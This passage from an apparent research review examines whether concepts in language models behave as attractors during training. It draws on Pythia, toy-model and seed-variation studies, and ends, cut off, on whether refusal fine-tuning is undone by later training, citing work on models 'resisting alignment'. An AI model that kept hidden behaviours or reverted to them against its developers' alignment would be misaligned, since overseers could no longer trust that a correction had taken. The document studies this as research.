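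One measurement in the crosscoder study shows that the change around step 1,000 involved more than a rotation. For each feature, the researchers calculated a dimensionality, which is roughly the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\| d_i \|^2}{\sum_j ( \hat d_i \cdot d_j )^2}$$

Here d is a decoder direction, and the hat means it has been scaled to length one. The formula uses only lengths and dot products, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change its value. In the two-feature example, each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.36), or 0.74, before and after the turn. Yet in both Pythia models, the total dimensionality of all features fell and then rose around step 1,000.

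The total can change even if the angles between features stay the same. In the example, shrinking the second feature to half its length lowers the total from 1.47 to 1.33. Old features that faded and new ones that grew could have had a similar effect in the real models.

A direct test would be to take activations for the same texts from the checkpoints at steps 512 and 2,000, fit a single rotation from one set to the other, and apply it to the features that exist at both. If the feature directions then agreed on new texts, the change was mostly a rotation of the whole space. If they were still far apart, the features had moved relative to one another. The test would need little compute, since McCann ran all the Pythia experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

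### Testing for a return without a fixed direction

After a disturbance, a feature could recover its meaning and function even though the whole space had rotated. Comparing the feature with its old direction would wrongly count this as a failure, so a fixed direction is the wrong test for a conceptual attractor. Researchers can instead compare the angles between features, which stay the same when all the features rotate together. They can also compare firing patterns (which tokens activate a feature and how strongly), as long as they first refit the SAE or rotate the activations.

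Probes can also follow a concept as its direction moves. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained new probes at each of 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B for 12 properties of words and sentences, such as parts of speech and types of named entity. They subtracted the score of a probe trained on random labels to allow for memorisation. Probe performance usually kept rising throughout training, so these concepts generally stayed readable.

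Wang and colleagues also measured what share of the loss gradient lay in the directions that each probe used, again relative to a probe for random labels. A common rotation would turn the gradient and those directions together, so the share wouldn't change. But the measure often rose and fell repeatedly, and about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. The relation between a concept and the loss therefore seems to keep changing in ways that rotation can't explain. Wang and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't show whether the model uses the concept.

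Researchers can measure a feature's causal effect by, for example, removing it and seeing how much the loss rises. McCann tested a related intervention using steering vectors, each the difference between a model's average activations on two sorts of text. Adding these vectors without rotation to the activations of models trained from other random seeds disturbed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would help, but has not reported that test.

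In a branch run, the text used for the alignment also matters. Suppose researchers disturb a feature for medical language, continue training, and then align the result with an undisturbed copy. If they fit the rotation on medical text, the rotation may cancel part of the remaining disturbance and make the feature look more fully restored than it is. They should fit it on text that doesn't involve the concept, and then check whether the medical feature has returned to its original position relative to the other features.

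## Do sudden changes during training point to attractors?

Some measurements of a model barely change for a while, then jump and stay near their new value. The turn in Pythia's feature directions around step 1,000 roughly fits this pattern. A model that leaves a plateau can produce the same curve even if there is only one basin of attraction, so the curve doesn't by itself show that the model fell into a new one.

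### A jump with only one stable outcome

The loss (1 − ab)², which is zero whenever the two weights multiply to 1, is enough to produce a jump. Suppose both weights start at the same small positive value, and let u be their product. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes u at the rate

$$u' = 4u(1-u)$$

Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly while they are small. If u starts at 0.001, it takes 1.18 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 1.10 to reach 0.9, then levels off at 1. If u starts at one millionth, it takes 2.90 units to reach 0.1, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 1.10. Starting training closer to the unstable state lengthens the wait before the jump, which makes the jump look more abrupt by comparison.

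Unless the weights start as exact opposites (a = −b), they always end with a product of 1. The product therefore has a single stable value, and a run's history has no lasting effect on it. The two-state system described earlier has two attractors, but when it starts at 0.001 it also changes little at first and then rises, so the shape of the curve doesn't show how many stable outcomes there are.

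### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

Real models have far too many weights for anyone to list their unstable states. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to make a partial list. It compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

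Each input represents a feature, and only one input is non-zero at a time. Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in the plane, and b contains a bias for each input.

Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons of arrows are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent would stay at such a point if it started exactly there, whether or not the point is stable. In the 5-gon, five arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth input. In a variant called 5⁺, the network instead outputs that input's average value, 1/12.

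| Arrangement | Loss | Local learning coefficient | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺-gon | 0.104 | about 5 | Left for the 5-gon |
| 5-gon | 0.069 | 7 | The last state in some runs, left for 5⁺ in others |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.062 | 8.5 | The last state in the runs that reached it |
| 6-gon | 0.048 | 8.5 | No observed transition led to it |

Other runs ended at 4-gons, some of which represent only two or three inputs. In every transition Chen and colleagues observed, the loss fell and the estimated local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, rose.

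In some runs, training jumped to the 5-gon and stayed there until the end, as if it had reached an attractor. In others, training left the 5-gon for an arrangement with a lower loss. A long flat stretch at the end of a run may therefore be a plateau that training hasn't left yet.

Chen and colleagues also set up the experiments to produce transitions. In the first set, they started 30 runs close to a 4-gon so that training would pass through states with high loss, and fewer than ten had a transition. They then started 400 runs from more varied weights, and these also had flat stretches at the losses of the known critical points.

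### What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. Take all the weights near a minimum whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks with ε as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and λ is the coefficient. For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, and in simple cases each direction in which the loss stays flat lowers it by a half. The loss (1 − ab)² has two weights and one flat direction, so λ is 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller then leaves a tenth of the volume. Without the flat direction, λ would be 1 and only a hundredth would remain.

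The toy network has 18 weights, counting the biases. At the 6-gon, rotating the whole figure is the only movement that leaves the loss unchanged. The other 17 directions affect the loss, and λ is half that number, 8.5. At the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This frees three more directions and lowers λ to 7.

The coefficient also stays the same under any smooth local change of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains. Rotating a model's activations together with the weights that read them therefore shouldn't change the coefficient.

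A theory of Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory uses λ to predict which solution is most probable after n training examples. The most probable solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \ln n + c$$

where L is its loss and c depends mainly on which weights were considered likely beforehand. With few examples, a simple solution can win despite its higher loss. As n grows, the loss matters more. For the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the formula puts the switch at n = 601, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from the probability distribution, they found it between 600 and 700.

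Gradient descent never made that switch, even with 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that a barrier may separate the two polygons, or that the transition is possible but rare. This is weak evidence for the strong claim, because runs on the same kind of data ended in different arrangements, some with a higher loss than the 6-gon. But the runs lasted only 4,500 or 5,000 passes through the data, so some of the final arrangements may have been plateaus. Pushing the network slightly away from each final arrangement and continuing to train would show which are stable.

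### Stages in small language models

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the coefficient to a language model with about 3 million weights and two attention layers. They estimated it at each checkpoint by letting noise move the weights, with a penalty for moving far from the checkpoint, and measuring the average rise in loss. A small rise means many nearby settings of the weights work about as well. They then divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing.

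| Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common longer phrases and begins to use token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| From 17,000 | No significant change found |

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main changes in the fifth stage as undetermined. Some changes also began before they were visible in the model's behaviour. The attention heads that later formed the induction circuit started sharing parts of the residual stream in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed.

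Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other random seeds, but this doesn't show that the stages end at attractors. The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, while their estimator gives a number for any checkpoint, including one that training is passing through. The penalty also pulls the weights back toward the checkpoint during the measurement, so a stable estimate doesn't show that training would bring them back.

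The theory is also incomplete. The coefficient fell in the third stage, but it rises in the standard examples of transitions in singular learning theory, and Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. They also haven't established that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly matched changes in the coefficient to known events after training, and that nobody has yet shown it can predict them in advance.

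Later work measures the coefficient for parts of a model. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), the curves for different attention heads started out similar and then diverged by head type. According to the paper, a leading hypothesis is that heads specialise because of structure in the data, which ordinary feature formation would also predict.

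### From word statistics to features in Pythia

Most of Pythia's tracked features begin to form around step 1,000, but the loss falls fastest before then. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* proposes that the model learns simple word frequencies in a first, statistical stage and features in a second.

To test this, the researchers compared the model's predicted token frequencies, P, with the true frequencies in text, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

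$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This divergence is zero if the two distributions match. It fell quickly to low values in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, both for single tokens (unigrams) and for each token given the one before it (bigrams).

A perfect language model would also reproduce these frequencies on average, so a low divergence alone doesn't show that the model has learned only these frequencies. The stronger evidence is that the training loss at that point was close to the lowest that a model using only these frequencies could reach.

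The features' total dimensionality fell and then rose around step 1,000, which fits this account. The researchers suggest that features present from initialization were compressed to make room for new ones. In Pythia-160M, the total eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions. It was lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because that model's crosscoder had fewer features.

Scores on grammar tests change in the same period. Pythia-1B was near chance on subject–verb agreement around step 60 and over 90% accurate by about step 2,000, according to Bayazit and colleagues. A smaller change occurred around step 500, perhaps because the model learned some kinds of agreement before others.

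The two stages and the rise in grammar scores could both happen without several basins. Word frequencies are easy to learn, and learning them lowers the loss a lot, so we expect gradient descent to learn them first. Regularities in text could also explain why other models go through similar stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares Pythia with other models, including GPT-2 models trained on a different corpus.

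### The readout changes in the same window

Pythia's readout also changes most in this period. *Learning to Read Out* dates the change to steps 512 to 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. It uses a score that combines six measures, such as how far feature directions turn, and is high only where several of them peak together. If the six measures were unrelated in time, the probability of a peak at least as high would be 0.005 for the two smaller Pythia models tested and 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B. OLMo 2 7B had a peak between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the probability was 0.12, so this peak could easily be due to chance.

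The readout also starts to group words by meaning during training. The researchers trained probes to recognise 35 broad categories, such as animals, from the readout's weights in Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end, and for 33 of the categories the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000.

At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe on the last activation could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A jump in the model's answers may therefore come from a change in the readout alone.

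In the small models with 31 million weights, the timing changed with the readout learning rate. The median readout feature peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate, and step 32 at four times the normal rate. The timing of a jump can therefore shift with a training setting that hardly affects the final loss.

It is also unclear how sudden the change in Pythia was, because the only public checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000 is step 1,000.

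### How much of this is the learning rate warm-up?

Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430, inside the window in which the readout changes most. If the rise is linear, the learning rates over the first 512 steps add up to the equivalent of 92 steps at the peak rate, while those over steps 512 to 1,600 add up to about 790. The weights can therefore move much further in that window, and a process that would look gradual at a constant learning rate could look sudden.

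*Learning to Read Out* describes one run that tests the effect of warm-up by halving it from 1,430 to 715 steps in a 31-million-weight model. The median readout feature still peaked at step 64, which seems to count against warm-up as the explanation, but the test may have been too coarse to detect an effect.

Suppose a feature peaks once the learning rates of all the steps so far add up to a fixed amount. During a straight-line warm-up of T steps, with the readout's rate multiplied by m, the sum after t steps is proportional to

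$$\frac{m\,t^2}{2T}$$

Multiplying the rate by four should then halve the time to the peak, as happened in the runs with different readout rates. Halving the warm-up should divide the time by √2, moving the peak from step 64 to about step 45. The nearest checkpoints are at steps 32 and 64, so the peak could easily still appear at 64. A warm-up four times as long would be a better test, because it should move the peak to step 128.

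Each setting was also run only once, and a peak at step 64 comes well before the window found in the larger models. Warm-up could therefore still explain at least part of that window.

### Phases in the geometry of activations

Warm-up also overlaps with the first of three phases that Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found in Pythia and OLMo models. They measured the effective rank of the last layer's activations, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction i, the effective rank is

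$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Two directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 2. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is only about 1.4.

Effective rank fell quickly while the learning rate was rising. It then doubled or tripled as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of phrases in the training data, and later fell again. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose suddenly around the start of this second fall, while accuracy on the science questions in another test improved throughout both the rise and the second fall.

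Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a simple model with a linear feature extractor. The phases appeared only when some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. When either condition was missing, the activations only spread out until they levelled off. Li and colleagues don't list a rising learning rate as a condition, so the first phase may not need warm-up. In this explanation, common tokens separate first and rare ones later have to reuse the strongest directions, so the phases don't require several stable outcomes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from the large models is mainly correlational. OLMo 2 7B also showed further expansion and contraction late in training.

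The geometry could still help researchers recognise a plateau. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that activations for different tokens are nearly parallel during long plateaus in the loss. If activations are nearly parallel while a measurement is flat, the model probably hasn't settled into a state where it distinguishes many concepts.

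### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss curve

A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden changes. If a model learns a hundred skills abruptly but at different times, its total loss can still fall smoothly. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a BERT model whose overall loss seemed to fall gradually while its performance on phrases of different lengths changed abruptly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes by splitting the loss in two ways. They followed each example separately, and they worked out how much of its change in loss came from movement along particular directions in weight space. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution of one interval is approximately

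$$\big(b \cdot \nabla L(x)\big)\,\big(b \cdot \Delta\theta\big)$$

where Δθ is the change in the weights. The method, called POLCA, adds a correction for curvature and groups examples whose loss along a direction changed in similar ways.

The first test of POLCA used a 9-million-weight transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves showed which digit of the answer was involved, but not whether the model had to carry a 1. At most 51% of the examples in any of those groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in one of the groups found with POLCA. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the POLCA groups included uses of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

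Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of the POLCA groups in the arithmetic model had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss was already flat. Grouping by ordinary loss found none. However, their formula places a breakthrough at the step where a curve's slope changes most, and even a gently bending curve has such a step. They also removed examples whose loss rose along the chosen direction, on average nearly half of them. The arithmetic result is good evidence that a flat loss can hide separate skills, but the percentage doesn't measure how many of those skills appeared suddenly.

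Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough points to a naturally discrete concept, which a model either knows or doesn't know. That would fit a system with two stable states. But the product ab also jumps, even though it passes through every intermediate value and is stable only at 1.

### What a jump can show

A sudden change during training shows that the earlier state wasn't stable enough to hold the model under the data, learning rate and noise at the time. It gives less information about the new state, which might be an attractor or another plateau. Distinguishing the two requires disturbing the run.

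Researchers can still use jumps to decide when to intervene. They could copy the checkpoint just before a jump, give each copy a slightly different push, and continue training them on the same data. In the two-weight example, almost any push near zero leads to a product of 1, whereas in the two-state system, pushes in opposite directions from zero lead to different attractors, and the copies would stay different.

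## Do disturbed or separately started training runs reach the same features?

To test how wide a range of starting points leads to the same outcome, researchers can disturb a training run partway through, which tests points near its original path, or start again from another seed, which tests a point far from that path.

The strong claim requires more than one stable outcome, so evidence for it must include runs on the same data that end up with different representations of a concept and stay different. In the two-state system described earlier, runs from different starting points can end at 1 or −1, while in the one-state system they all end at 1. If every seed produces the same representation, the result therefore favours ordinary feature formation, even though many starting points can also lead to an attractor with a wide basin.

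### Pushing one of two identical copies

Kwok and colleagues tested pushes with an experiment they call spawn-and-perturb:

1. Choose a network's initial weights, either random or from a pretrained model.
2. Train the network up to step t.
3. Make two copies, and add a small change of size σ to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches in the same order.
5. Measure how much the two finished networks differ.

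The push was either random noise or the gradient from one extra batch. The push's size, σ, is relative to the network's initial weights, so a σ of 0.01 means a push about 1% as large. Without a push, the two copies stayed identical.

The main measure of difference is the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are the final weights of the two copies and L is the training loss, the barrier is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta') \Big]$$

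Kwok and colleagues mixed the two networks' weights in 11 proportions and checked how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two networks' own losses. If the loss didn't rise above that line, they counted the networks as in the same loss basin, which is a region of low loss and not a basin of attraction.

Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier. A push of only 0.01% before training led to a large barrier, as did changing a single weight. The same pushes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a push of about 10% still produced a barrier.

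The early gain in stability can't come from a falling learning rate, because the rate was still rising then. The later gain might come from the linear fall in the rate that followed, from late pushes having less time to grow, or from both. A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the barriers caused by pushes at the very start.

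### What a loss barrier can miss

A loss barrier between two training runs is weak evidence about whether they learned different concepts, as the loss (1 − ab)² shows. If both weights start at 0.001, training takes them to a = 1 and b = 1. If a tiny push first moves both to −0.001, they end at a = −1 and b = −1. Halfway between these endpoints, both weights are zero and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. The early push sends the weights to a different loss basin, but the product ab still reaches 1, its only stable value.

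Kwok and colleagues checked for one version of this problem. They reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible, and the barriers didn't shrink. They also compared the networks' activations with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let K be a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activation, and let K′ be the same table for the other network. Then

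$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} K'_{ij}}{\| K \| \, \| K' \|}$$

CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and rotating the activations doesn't change it. Pairs with higher barriers were less similar by this measure. Averaging the outputs of less similar pairs gave more accurate predictions, which suggests that the networks in each pair made different mistakes. All the networks classified 88% to 90% of test images correctly.

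So disturbing the networks early in training did change what they computed. But CKA and barriers describe whole networks, and Kwok and colleagues didn't track any specific concept. Two networks could both detect wheels, for example, and still classify unusual pictures of trucks differently.

A barrier of zero also doesn't mean that training undid the push. In one test, Kwok and colleagues pretrained a larger classifier on one set of images, then trained it further on another. With a push of 0.001% near the start of this further training, the copies ended 39.4 apart in weight space. A push a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases, so the copies drifted apart within the same loss basin. The weights didn't return to a single point, much as a push to a or b leaves the system at a different point on the curve ab = 1.

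### Longer pretraining can make a language model less stable

Kwok and colleagues tested language models only during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. They started from three checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of models made by repeating the training of Google's BERT with different seeds. The most heavily pretrained checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks, QNLI (deciding whether a passage answers a question) and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

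| Pretraining steps | QNLI accuracy after fine-tuning | RTE accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 84% | 64% |
| 200,000 | 89% | 64% |
| 2,000,000 | 91% | 66% |

The least stable checkpoint was therefore also the most accurate. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics problems for 5,000 steps, starting from checkpoints saved after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and found that longer pretraining could again reduce stability.

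Kwok and colleagues suggest that the final MultiBERT checkpoint may have overfit its pretraining data. They point to its lower accuracy on these tasks before fine-tuning, such as 44% on QNLI compared with 54% for the earliest checkpoint. But QNLI has only two possible answers, so both scores are close to chance and provide little evidence about the cause.

These results are evidence against the idea that pretraining steadily deepens the basins around a model's concepts, since we might then expect later checkpoints to be harder to disturb. The evidence is only indirect, because fine-tuning replaces the loss that shaped those concepts.

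### Ten runs of each Pythia model

A new seed changes the starting point far more than these pushes do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the original for each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, making ten runs per size. Each seed changes both the initial weights and how the documents are divided into batches, so a difference between runs could come from either.

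Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kappa measures how often two runs give the same answer, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement with the original run peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two runs would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%.

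Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because all the models were giving the same wrong default answers, so it probably doesn't mean that the runs shared more concepts at that stage. The later disagreement is also hard to interpret, because models this small get many of the questions wrong, and two runs may differ only because they are guessing.

The runs were more alike in the information that could be read from their internal states. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, named entities and topic. The probes' scores were similar across seeds and rose over the same period, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Because each model had its own probes, the similar scores show that the same information became readable in every run, but not that the runs represented it in the same way. The shared timing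 may be partly due to the learning rate, which followed the same schedule in every run. The angle between the probes of successive checkpoints peaked near the end of warm-up and then fell roughly in line with the learning rate.

In two of the ten PolyPythias runs of the largest model, the loss spiked, test scores dropped suddenly, and the models finished well below the others. Their weight statistics had begun to diverge from those of the other runs long before the scores fell. These two runs are the clearest sign in PolyPythias of a second outcome, but the models got worse in general rather than learning a different version of some concept. They may also have been recovering too slowly to finish before the learning rate decayed.

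Ten runs are too few to rule out a less common outcome. If 10% of starting points led to a different representation of a concept, all ten runs would still agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With 50 runs, the chance that all would agree is about 0.5%.

*Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 talk by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, describes variants of a larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, that differ in their initial weights, data order or subset of the data. The variants' output distributions differed but became more similar during training. We would expect this even if their features were unrelated, since models that each get closer to the true next-token probabilities must also get closer to one another.

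### Attention heads are less repeatable than the residual stream

Similar outputs can come from different internal parts. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head takes information from earlier tokens in its own pattern. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They used 50 seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five for each with 12.

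For each attention head in one model, the best match in another model is the head in the same layer with the most similar attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts. A head's stability is its cosine similarity to this best match, averaged over all the other models. In one eight-layer configuration, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop in stability there was larger in deeper models.

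A score of 0.70 may be less impressive than it looks. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a similarity above zero. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, while another attends only to the current token. Their similarity is 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, and part of that drop could come from this decline in the similarity between unrelated heads.

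The dip in the middle layers could have a similar cause. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within a middle layer differ more from one another than heads within an early or late layer do. When all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them will make a good match, but a head unlike the others in its layer has fewer possible matches in another model.

Switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) separately from the gradient step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models but hardly changed how well those models predicted text. The same data therefore allow several arrangements of heads that work about equally well, and the training method affects how often runs agree. This is part of what the strong claim requires, but heads are components of the model, and two different sets of them could produce the same concept.

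When Bali and colleagues compared the residual stream across seeds using CKA, it was consistently more stable than the attention heads. This fits the idea that runs reach similar representations by different means. But CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variation, so a few massive activations could make two residual streams look alike even if most of their features differed. McCann compared Pythia seeds and found that individual features matched only moderately, even after rotation.

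### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers expect separately trained systems to learn the same concepts because of the way the world is structured. John Wentworth set out this idea in his 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first part of the hypothesis is that a short summary usually contains everything about a system that matters far away from it. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas in a closed box predict most of the gas's effects on its surroundings, and the positions of individual molecules hardly matter. The second part is that many kinds of minds and machines will learn approximately the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use.

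One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes the "useful abstraction hypothesis", that short summaries work well, from the stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis", that each phenomenon has only one natural summary. The commenter doubts the stronger version because cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently, although human brains are much alike. Another commenter gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, whose way of thinking about position was so unlike a modern map that anthropologists struggled to understand it.

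In a reply, someone, apparently Wentworth, concedes that people who never see snow may have no concept of it, but claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. This means that two people who both have the concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it.

The hypothesis is about which summaries the world makes useful, not how training responds to a disturbance, so it doesn't imply that discrete concepts are separate attractors. If each phenomenon has a unique natural summary, runs on good data should converge on it from almost any starting point, as in the one-state system. The weaker version of the hypothesis is more compatible with the strong claim, because several summaries of the same data could be useful and a run's history might determine which one it learns.

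### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its critics

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data, even on images and on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

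They also show mathematically what the shared representation could be. Consider a model that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from random moments. Under idealised assumptions, its best representation f satisfies

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \ln \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where P(a | b) is the probability of finding a near b, and c is a constant. If "butter" appears in 1% of all passages but 8% of those that mention "bread", the logarithm is ln 8, or about 2.08. If images and text both recorded every event fully, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the dot products. The formula allows separate models to differ by a rotation, because it fixes only dot products. It also describes the minimum of a loss, which depends on the data and not on the path that training took.

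To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used pairs of Wikipedia images and captions. For each pair, they compared the ten most similar images according to a vision model with the ten most similar captions according to a language model. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest overlap was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong alignment.

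Part of the apparent convergence may come from how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that CKA tends to be higher for wider models, even when their activations are unrelated. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language model performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations are becoming more similar in which inputs are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

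That conclusion is also disputed. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best of many layer pairs. When they used a fixed middle or final layer instead, corrected CKA still rose with language model size, so they consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports shared structure beyond local neighbourhoods, using the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links just join an input to its nearest neighbour.

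Even clear convergence wouldn't show what models converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for alignment overwhelming but reports no consensus on what models align to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since models may share only the statistics of their data.

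### Shared data would produce agreement anyway

The main objection to using any of this as evidence for attractors is that runs with the same data and objective should also agree under ordinary feature formation. If a feature for plural nouns lowers the loss, gradient descent should tend to build it from any seed. The three causes that Huh and colleagues propose likewise explain why few good solutions exist, and none of them depends on a run's history. The objection also applies to models with different objectives, because images and text contain many of the same regularities.

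Shi and colleagues add that the training procedure and the objective affect which kinds of agreement are reliable across runs. They proved this for two simple models, although results from trained networks contradicted several of their predictions. The effect of AdamW on attention heads also suggests that agreement between seeds depends on the training method.

Disagreement between runs would be more informative than agreement. To support the strong claim, runs on the same data would have to fall into groups that represent a concept differently, and runs in each group would have to return to that group's version after a small disturbance. Kwok and colleagues disturbed networks but didn't track their concepts, and van der Wal and colleagues only compared undisturbed runs. PolyPythias would suit an experiment that combines the two methods, because its developers released the checkpoints and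 the data order for every seed.

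## Does further training pull a model back to concepts it already had?

Developers often run a rough version of the push-and-continue experiment unintentionally. They fine-tune a finished model, for example to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else later trains it on other data. The old behaviour often comes back quickly. We would expect this if the old concepts were attractors, but two simpler explanations are also possible. The later data may reinforce the old behaviour, or the fine-tuning may have hidden the behaviour without removing the underlying representation.

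| Explanation | Further training on neutral data | Speed compared with a model that never had the concept | Inside the model while the behaviour is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pulls the model back to the old state | The concept returns | Probably faster | The representation may be damaged or missing |
| Fine-tuning never removed the representation | The concept may stay hidden | Faster | The representation is still there |
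| The later data reward the concept | The concept doesn't return | The same | The representation may be missing |

### The compression argument for elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a small amount of further training can return them to their pretrained behaviour. They treat a model as a compressor because a program can use its predictions to store text, with a token of probability p taking −log₂ p bits. This is the token's training loss converted to bits, so better prediction means better compression.

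Suppose a model compresses a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ (examples of how the developers want it to behave) and a little new data D₃. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly it compresses the first two, and let l be the size of D₃ relative to D₂. Ji and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\Big( k \, \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} \Big), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

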